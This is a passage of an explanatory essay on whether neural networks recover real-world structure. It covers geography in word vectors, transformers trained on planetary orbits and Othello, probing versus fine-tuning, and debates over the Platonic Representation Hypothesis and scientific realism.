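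Some of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so each vector represents only one Paris or one Henry. These reached 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, close to Llama-2's 0.82 for the same people. Llama-2 was still much more precise for places, with half of its answers within 760 kilometers of the truth, compared with 2,450 kilometers for the article vectors.

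*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why places and dates are so easy to read from counts of how often words occur together. In one experiment, the researchers deleted every case of two different months' names occurring near each other from their Wikipedia counts. The resulting word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, presumably because words about weather, holidays and harvests connect neighboring months. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues need only a few examples to define a direction in a model's output along which texts line up by date or place.

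The word vectors weaken the claim that language models contain a map. But because such a simple method recovers the rough layout of the Earth, they strengthen the claim that text carries that layout whether or not anyone writes down coordinates. Learning the layout would then help a model predict text. The within-country results suggest that Llama-2 represents a great deal about which places belong together and a little about where they lie relative to each other, though this remains in doubt.

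### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits provide a sharper test because the difference between predicting and explaining them is well known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law explains many other things, including the tides.

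Some orbits are compatible with more than one force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a planet on a perfectly circular orbit. Gravity would keep it there, but so would a spring-like force that grows with distance, if the two forces are equal at that radius. Even a perfect recording of the orbit, however long, would fit both laws. Releasing the planet from rest at twice the distance would distinguish them, because the spring-like force there would be eight times as strong as gravity. If the measurements are noisy, repeating the release helps. In the paper's example, a guess based on one measurement would be wrong about 25 percent of the time, while a guess based on the average of ten would be wrong about 1.5 percent of the time.

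The best-known experiment on planets avoids this problem by using ellipses of many shapes. A spring-like force also produces ellipses, but with the sun at the center, so the data rule it out. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted very well, with an R-squared above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was.

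The researchers then asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers.

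The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In the formula for the second sample, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on the distance between planet and star. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it copied the forces from the most similar known cases. From this method's answers, the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

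The simple method received each planet's mass, but the network could not work it out from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. This arguably made the comparison unfair. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the network two known forces from every test orbit. In the solar system test, they also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant, but the network's answers were still poor. They then trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. The formula was wrong again, though this time the force weakened with distance.

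### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and the network might have learned Newton's mechanics in a form that this test missed. So Vafa and colleagues developed a broader test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalizes from a few examples. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, the network's predictions for new cases reveal the assumptions it tends to rely on.

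The simplest case is a walker on a row of five positions who starts at position 1. The data list only the steps: left, right or stay. The walks "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks the position should treat them alike. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose the hidden state to test for, in this case the walker's position.
2. They invent a task that depends only on the state. For example, they assign 0 or 1 to each position at random and label 100 walks according to where they end.
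3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples and record its answers for other walks.
4. They repeat this with 100 different tasks, using a fresh copy of the network each time.
5. They compare the answers for pairs of walks. Two walks that end at the same position should get the same answer in every task, and two that end at different positions should often get different answers.

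The transformer scored 0.48 for walks with the same endpoint and 0.68 for walks with different endpoints, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the answers carry no information about the state. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had predicted only legal steps before fine-tuning, so this difference could not be seen in their prediction scores.

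For the planets, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each invented task is a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers compared the network's answers with those of a model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers concluded that it had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

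The results for Othello were mixed. On the invented tasks, a transformer trained on Othello games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But training had taught the network something useful about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks on a larger task, deciding which color had more discs, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent.

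Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had discs of the wrong color but still allowed exactly the right moves. Next-move prediction rewards a network for telling boards apart only as far as their differences affect the next moves. A transformer can in principle use the rest of the board to predict later moves, but these networks didn't seem to generalize from it.

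The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times, with numbers for ten of them, and had to supply the other 440 numbers. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though all three models were trained on a great deal of text about Newton. The test measured whether a model applies a law without a cue, and it covered only five solar systems.

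### Reading a network or retraining it

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning the network to examine it destroyed the physics it had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on it to predict the force. In 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was easier to read from the network than from the data.

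They also looked at what fine-tuning had changed. The original training data contained stars with a wide range of masses, but the fine-tuning data contained only stars of a single mass. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the affected parts of the network, but the mass was not. The network could not express Newton's law without the distance.

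Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In simulations of exploding stars, no network that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the gas well, and the linear probes found almost nothing about its energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the answer during the test. One of the networks did better on simulations of turbulent gas. A linear probe and symbolic regression applied to that network gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5.

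This is a serious problem for the claim that the orbit network contained no physics. It is less of a problem for the claim that the network could not apply physics to a new task, since people who use such networks do fine-tune them. A linear probe also has to be trained on many true forces. If a network encodes several features of the distance, a weighted sum of them may come close to the force even if the network never computes it. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in the force. A separate study from the same period found scores at least that high in a network that mainly encoded ellipses.

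### Ellipses or forces

That study, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traces the missing law to three design choices in the original experiment.

The first was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so neighboring bins are at first no more related than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the true coordinates from the tokens of the trained network that the first team had released, and got an R-squared of about 0.86. On the network's internal map, a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud of points, and a network that doesn't represent distances accurately can't compute a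 force that depends on them.

More data would help, but finer bins need more of it. In a simpler test with points moving back and forth along a line, the error of the internal map grew as the 1.33 power of the number of bins and shrank as the 1.15 power of the amount of data, so doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

An alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are close from the start. The first team had tried this, but it worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors build up when the network predicts many steps ahead. It uses its own slightly wrong predictions as input, and eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well despite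 them. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set they tried.

This network predicted orbits well but did not use Newton's method. Given up to 100 earlier positions, it seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width, could be read from the network almost perfectly, with an R-squared of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

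The third change was to let the network see only the two latest positions. Two points don't determine an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. Suppose a planet is moving straight away from its star, and its distance has just grown from 1.90 to 2.00. Without gravity, it would reach 2.10 at the next step. In these simulations, gravity reduces that by about 0.01, to 2.09. That 0.01 is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, so the network has to compute the acceleration to predict the next position. In this network, the R-squared was about 0.999 for the force and only about 0.9 for the ellipse.

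| Positions visible to the network | R-squared for the force | R-squared for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as general assumptions: space is continuous, predictions should be robust to small errors, and the future depends on the recent past. None of these contains the inverse-square law, so the network had to learn from the orbits how strongly gravity pulls at each distance. The same design trained on planets held by springs would presumably have learned the force of the springs instead.

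But the researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need exactly two. Someone studying an unknown system would not know that and could not have learned it from the training loss. The network with the long window made smaller errors when predicting many steps ahead, so anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the one that had learned ellipses. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction leads to a more faithful picture of the process behind the data, because the more accurate predictor encoded the force less precisely.

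Kepler's laws also describe real orbits, so a network that has found them has found structure in the world. Newton's law is better because it also covers cases that the orbits don't include, such as a planet released from rest, but the training task didn't require the network to handle those cases. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass, and their probes could only find quantities they had thought to look for.

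Yuan and Liu prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, a learner can recover a physical law to any desired accuracy exactly when, for every two candidate laws, some available experiment would give different results. The researcher therefore has to supply a set of candidate laws and a set of experiments. If the only experiment is watching circular orbits, no network design can rule out a spring force. Data from elliptical orbits can rule it out, but whether a network uses that information depends partly on its design.

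### Cells, proteins and sensations

Outside simulations, nobody has the true rules to compare with, so the tests are less conclusive. One example is single-cell sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. The counts for a gene vary partly because the cells differ and partly because the machine reads some cells more thoroughly than others. Garg asked whether scGPT, a large model trained on such data, represents the real differences between cells or only how thoroughly the machine read each one.

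Since nobody knows the true variability of a gene, Garg divided the cells of each dataset into two random halves, estimated the variability from one half and gave the model the other. The "truth" in this test is therefore an estimate from the same kind of measurement that the model received. In one dataset, a probe on scGPT scored 0.81, while a baseline that used only the thoroughness of the reading scored 0.60. In another, the probe scored 0.57 and the baseline 0.13. The model recovered a similar share of the gap between the baseline and the highest score the data allowed, 57 percent in the first dataset and 52 percent in the second. Across four datasets the share ranged from 28 to 57 percent, so the model had learned part of the biology and missed a good deal of it.

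Protein models raise the same question about physics. They train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and researchers have used probes to argue that they encode the shapes proteins fold into. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a mutation in the other for the protein to keep working. Over millions of years, these paired mutations leave a pattern in the sequences of related proteins. A model can learn which amino acids touch from that pattern, without computing any of the forces that fold the protein.

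A model that had learned only the pattern of mutations in related proteins would still be right about which amino acids are in contact, much as the word vectors are right about the rough position of cities. But it would have little evidence for predicting how a protein folds if the protein has few known relatives or was designed from scratch by a chemist. A model that had learned the physical forces should still be able to predict the fold in those cases.

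Video gives a model a more direct view of physical events than text does, but prediction alone still doesn't determine what the model learns from them. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of videos instead of every pixel. Yuan and Liu note that such training can produce useful abstractions, but does not by itself specify which physical quantities a model should recover or which experiment would identify them. A model could learn from many videos that dropped cups fall, yet not represent how their speed depends on time.

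Text contains a surprising amount of information about things that people normally learn through their senses. Barenholtz cites a 2022 study by Grand and colleagues, who recovered people's ratings of size, danger and temperature from static word vectors. They drew a line through the vectors from one opposite to the other, such as from "small" to "large", and checked where other words fell along it. The test compares the vectors with people's judgments of how big or hot things are, rather than with physical measurements.

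The same approach partly works for pain. Barenholtz used sentences that describe a situation and end with "I feel:", some about painful events and others about fear, sadness or neutral events. When a painful sentence was paired with one of the others, averaged word vectors ranked the painful one higher 85 to 88 percent of the time. For 25 language models, the figure was 91 to 100 percent. The word vectors separated pain from intense pleasure only 66 to 71 percent of the time, but the researchers who tested the language models reported that all of them could tell the two apart.

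The language models have therefore learned more about people's descriptions of pain than just which words occur together in them. These tests can't show whether a model represents anything about pain beyond those descriptions, because the sentences and their labels all come from people who wrote about it.

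## Do different models converge on one picture, and is it a picture of reality?

Researchers can look for the rules of Othello or gravity inside a network because they already know those rules. Nobody has a complete set of rules for photographs or ordinary text, so some researchers compare models with each other instead. If models with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, develop similar representations, the reason might be that the data come from the same world.

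### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training tasks and data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a model that learns enough from either kind recovers the reality that casts them. Sutskever had made a similar claim about text. Researchers can test the new version because it implies that a model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text should become more alike as they improve.

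Two models are hard to compare because their representations may have different lengths, and the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which items have similar representations within each model, using the mutual nearest-neighbor score. For each photograph in a set, they list the ten others with the closest representations in each model and count how many are on both lists. If three of the ten neighbors match, the photograph scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all the photographs. It is 1 if the lists always match, and about 0.01 if the models are unrelated and the set has 1,024 photographs.

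They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models had different designs and training methods, and some had trained only on computer-generated images. They also tested each model on 19 image classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model got at least 80 percent of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had similar neighborhoods, while those that solved few had less in common with each other.

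To compare vision and language models, the researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting web text agreed more with the vision models, and better vision models agreed more with the language models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

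The scores were low. The highest was 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two out of ten neighbors on average. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

They propose three causes for the convergence:

- **Many tasks.** A model that only has to tell day from night can do so by brightness. If it also has to count boats and recognize faces, fewer representations will work. Predicting all kinds of text amounts to a very large number of tasks.
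- **Capacity.** A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to compute the best one. Two small networks may both fall short of it, in different ways.
- **Simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but networks tend to find simple fits. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

These are good reasons to expect models to become alike, but they would also apply to two large networks trained on readings from the sinking pier. Both would probably find the same simple, accurate description of the readings, but both would get the sea level wrong. To conclude that the shared representation is also true, one has to assume something about the data.

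### What the models would converge on

Huh and colleagues make that assumption explicit in a mathematical argument. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events, which a learner observes through some instrument. The learner is contrastive, like the models trained on two views of the same car. The argument goes as follows:

1. The training program gives the learner pairs of observations, a and b. Half are real pairs, which occurred close together in time. The program makes the other half by drawing two observations at random.
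2. Let P(a) be the probability of observing a, and P(a,b) the probability that a real pair consists of a and b. A random pair consists of a and b with probability P(a)P(b).
3. The learner has to estimate how likely it is that a given pair is real. Its loss is lowest when its estimates match the frequencies, so the best odds are P(a,b) divided by P(a)P(b).
4. The learner computes the logarithm of these odds by multiplying its representations of a and b, number by number, and adding up the products. This sum measures how similar the two representations are.
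5. At the lowest loss, the similarity of a and b is therefore log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

This last quantity is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero if they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. If the share of real pairs is not one half, every similarity shifts by the same constant. A network can reproduce these numbers exactly only if the world is smooth enough, in a technical sense.

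A second learner might observe the same events through a different instrument. If both instruments are one-to-one, so that an event always produces the same observation and different events produce different observations, then each observation has the same probability as the event behind it. Both learners therefore approach the same similarities, even if one receives pixels and the other words.

For example, a harbor might have two boat clubs, one with red boats and one with white boats. Each club has as many motorboats as sailboats, and each of the four combinations of color and type makes up a quarter of all arrivals. Club members like to travel together, so the next boat to arrive has the same color as the last one 90 percent of the time, but it is equally likely to be a motorboat or a sailboat. A camera on the pier records each boat's color and type, while a microphone detects only whether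 it has an engine.

| Instrument | Two arrivals in a row | P(a,b) | P(a)P(b) | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Red motorboat, red sailboat | 0.1125 | 0.0625 | 0.59 |
| Camera | Red motorboat, white motorboat | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | −1.61 |
| Microphone | Engine, no engine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Microphone | Engine, engine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A learner trained on the camera's pictures will group the boats by club. So will a learner trained on the log of a harbor master who always writes "red motorboat" or "white sailboat", because the log is also one-to-one. The proof doesn't apply to the microphone, which doesn't capture color. For the microphone, every logarithm is zero, so a learner trained only on the sound will find no two arrivals that belong together, even after a century of recordings.

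Huh and colleagues' proof assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, but real photographs and captions leave some of it out. For example, words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how far models trained on them can agree. In a small test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths. As they expected, longer captions led to higher agreement between language models and vision models.

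Even in the ideal case, the learners converge only on which events tend to occur together. In the weather station's table, the pointwise mutual information of a storm and a low needle is ln [0.27 / (0.30 × 0.34)], or about 0.97, whatever causes them to occur together.

### Colors in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the argument on colors. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a standard collection of small photographs and calculated the pointwise mutual information of their colors. They arranged the colors in a three-dimensional space so that pairs with high mutual information were close together. To compare this arrangement with language, they put 20 color words into sentences such as "This color is red", took a language model's representations of the words and arranged the representations in the same way.

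Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a standard color space in which equal distances are meant to match equal differences in color as people see them. Abdou and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar match for language models. The pixel result is more surprising because nobody told the program which colors look alike. But similar colors tend to occur together in photographs, because neighboring pixels often belong to the same surface, and light and shadow change its color gradually.

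This is some of the best evidence that pictures and text contain the same structure. The models have recovered something real, but part of it is a fact about human vision, because CIELAB describes how people see color and light itself has a different structure. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people see them as fairly close. Camera makers design sensors with three color channels to suit human eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, would need a different color space.

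### Agreement by chance

Several papers in 2026 re-examined the comparison between vision and language. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

One reason is width, the number of entries in each representation. Many studies use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including very different ones. CKA should ideally be zero for random representations, but with a limited number of items it is roughly proportional to the width divided by the number of items. Wider models therefore look more alike. The nearest-neighbor score has much less of this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbors and the number of items.

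The other reason is that deeper models allow more comparisons between layers, which tends to raise the highest score by chance. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, keeping the highest score means choosing the best of 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the best of 100.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the highest score over all layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed. A score at or below the threshold became 0, and a perfect score remained 1. For example, if the raw score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

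Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Better models still agreed more on which items were neighbors, though they did not agree on the distances between them. The researchers call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

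Later papers dispute whether the larger layout really differs between models. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA depends on how similar items are, while the nearest-neighbor score depends only on which ones are closest. To compare the larger layout without using distances, they connected all the items in each model by the shortest network of links and counted the links the two networks shared. After the correction, this overlap also grew as models became more capable. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

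Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 percent of the shared links connect an item to its single nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also question the correction of CKA. For one family of language models, correcting the highest score over all layers turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, such as the last one, the correction did not reverse the trend. They consider it an open question whether the larger layouts converge. The papers do agree that better vision and language models share more neighbors, at least in a set of about a thousand items.

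### A larger set of neighbors

In a set of only a thousand items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, and two models can agree on it because nothing better is available. In a set of millions, a vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might choose a caption about the same make of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the ten nearest neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 on the single nearest neighbor. In a set of one million items, stronger language models no longer agreed noticeably more with the vision model on the ten nearest neighbors than weaker ones did.

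Ten neighbors are the closest 1 percent of a set of 1,024, but less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of a set of 15 million, so the test on the larger set is much stricter. When Koepke and colleagues used the closest 1 percent at every set size, the agreement stayed about the same, and stronger language models did better again. Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse is at least partly an effect of this change of scale. But the stricter test doesn't explain all of the collapse, because two vision models or two language models continued to agree well on the larger sets. Models of the same kind share fine distinctions that vision and language models don't share with each other.

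Short captions could limit the agreement between vision and language models, since a caption such as "a car on a street" omits the angle. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for images from a thousand categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two vision models. When the researchers ranked all pairs of images by distance and compared the rankings, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent. They attribute the high CKA result to a few broad directions along which the images vary most.

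They also repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the old trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on the original study's two measures, language prediction and common sense. The vision models were the same as before, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

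Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it, such as a bat's world of echoes. In this analogy, the two kinds of models have worlds that overlap in their broad categories and differ in the details.

The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 is strong evidence that present models are not close to a single representation, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they reflect reality. A model that sorts cars by angle and a model that sorts them by make would disagree about which cars are neighbors, yet neither would be wrong, because both kinds of similarity are real.

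### Reasons to expect more convergence

Supporters of the hypothesis have also tried to explain why models agree more on which items are close together than on the overall layout. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a representation is roughly a sum of attributes. A model might represent a picture of a lighthouse by adding up its directions for "tower", "white" and "coast". Different models would largely agree on which attributes the picture has, but give them different weights and directions. A white church tower by the sea would be close to the lighthouse in each model because the two pictures share all three attributes, but the distances between unrelated pictures could differ a lot from model to model.

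One test of this idea used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a representation down into a small number of active features. These features often agreed across vision and language models better than the original representations did. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Their disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If so, some of the disagreement is noise that more data would remove.

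There are also formal proofs for particular training methods. In October 2026, LeCun, who co-wrote the Meta AI essay on self-supervised learning, published one together with Randall Balestriero. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by giving similar representations to two views of the same thing. They prove that a model of this type trained only on images and another trained only on text will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under these conditions:

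- The world has a finite number of states, and every state looks different in each kind of data.
- Both models train on pairs that relate the same states of the world with the same frequencies.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss, and only one representation achieves it, apart from rotations.

They credit Ziyin and Chuang with a proof for another case, deep linear networks. Both results are about idealized learners, but the new one leads to a practical prediction. A text model trained on two damaged copies of the same caption can match them by the writer's wording, which no image contains. Two different captions of the same photograph mainly have the photograph in common, so a model trained on those should agree more with vision models.

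On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, a text model with 109 million parameters scored highest with DINOv2 when it was trained on different captions of the same images. It scored 0.184, compared with 0.111 when trained to predict the next token and 0.088 when trained with damaged copies. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large, scored 0.154. The 0.184 figure excludes a fourth training run, which used a different setting and scored only 0.121.

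The result suggests that training is part of the reason ordinary language models agree only moderately with vision models. But the better model's training data included information that came from images. Its training pairs marked which texts describe the same photograph, and most of the texts were written by a captioning program that processes images with CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions together. Even with this information, the two models shared fewer than two neighbors out of ten.

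Convergence also occurs in scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that their representations agree and that better models of the forces between atoms are more alike. Captions can't explain this agreement. But when tested on structures very unlike their training data, almost all the models produced representations that were similar because they contained little information.

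### Common causes of agreement

How much we can learn about the world from agreement between models depends on how separate their sources of error are. Similarly, several tide gauges on the same sinking pier will agree with each other and all be wrong. Gauges on different piers are a better check because the piers are unlikely to sink at the same rate.

If two language models are trained on largely the same web pages, and most of those pages repeat a false belief about bats, both models will learn that people write it. Their agreement is not additional evidence that the belief is true. A vision model and a language model are more independent, since a camera records a scene whether or not anyone describes it. They are still not fully independent, because someone chose to take the photograph and put it on Wikipedia, and the person who wrote the caption had usually seen the picture. Huh and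 colleagues mention another reason models might agree, which is that researchers often want AI systems to reason as people do and may favor designs that lead to human-like representations.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different models' representations share a structure but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. They suggest three other possible sources: the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, and the conditions of human life on Earth. All available data come from the same planet and mostly from the same species.

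Some of the studies they review make it unlikely that web data alone explains the convergence. Schnaus and colleagues matched images to categories using only the internal layout of a vision model and a language model, without any paired examples. They got 51.1 percent right on a test where guessing would get 10 percent. Cichy and colleagues showed people and monkeys 92 pictures of objects and found similar patterns of brain activity in both. Monkeys don't read captions, but they have eyes and brains much like ours and live among objects of similar size, so this result doesn't rule out the other two sources.

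Models can agree because they share an environment or because they share a mistake. If they agree because they all have data about animals, rivers and furniture on Earth, the agreement comes from something in the world, even if a learner on another planet would need other categories. To show that it comes from a shared mistake, critics have to identify an error common to all the sources, such as a false belief in most of the text or a bias in how people take photographs.

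### What the shared structure is about

Even if better data and training eventually made all models agree, we would still have to ask what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, approach this question through a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in the 1980s. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The correlations fit two interpretations equally well. The state may represent dogs, as we would like to say, so that its response to the horse is a mistake, or it may represent "dog, or horse in bad light", so that there is no mistake.

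A second network with the same habit doesn't settle what either network's state represents, because the second state has the same two descriptions. According to a group of theories called teleosemantics, a state represents dogs if its job is to help the system deal with dogs. In the original theories, a state gets its job from evolution, which networks don't have. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also give a state its job. To apply it, researchers would have to find out how the rest of the network uses the state and how that use leads to success or failure. Unlike a high nearest-neighbor score, the experiment in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves is evidence of this kind.

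*Reality and Practice* interprets the same mathematics differently. The paper accepts both the convergence and the formal argument, but points out that the argument contains only relations between observations. The learners converge on a statistic about which observations occur together, and nothing in the proof requires an ideal object behind them. The alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category need not have any one thing in common. Board games, football and solitaire are all games because of many overlapping similarities, and because people call them games. On this reading, models converge on human practice at a certain time. If people began to use words and pictures differently, models would converge on something different.

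This seems right for a word like "game". It is less convincing for rivers and mountains, whose positions do not depend on how anyone talks. *Reality and Practice* also allows that physical constraints shape human practice. The two readings are closer than the name of the hypothesis suggests. Huh and colleagues note that one could treat the joint distribution of the observations as the Platonic reality itself, without assuming any further world behind it.

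### Lessons from the history of science

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that scientific theories get closer to the truth as science advances. The best-known argument for this view is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The corresponding argument about models is that they could not predict so well and agree so much unless they were approaching an accurate picture of the world.

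The philosopher Larry Laudan argued against this view in his 1981 paper "A Confutation of Convergent Realism". He listed theories that were successful in their time but whose central objects do not exist. Chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Physicists explained heat as the flow of a fluid called caloric, and light as waves in an ether that filled all space. In the late 19th century, most physicists believed in the ether, and excellent predictions supported it. A very good predictor may therefore be wrong about what exists, even when many others agree with it.

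Realists reply with the example of Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s used an ether theory to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but modern electromagnetic theory keeps his equations. Some philosophers conclude that successful theories are right about the structure of the world, meaning the relations between things, even when they are wrong about the things themselves. This position suits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because nearest-neighbor scores and pointwise mutual information also measure relations.

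It faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied, and Russell conceded, that such knowledge would be almost empty. Suppose a model arranges four harbors in a ring, so that each is next to two others. You can define a relation that forms the same ring among any four objects, such as coins, by listing which ones count as "next to" each other. So if all we know is that some relation among four things forms a ring, we know only that there are at least four things.

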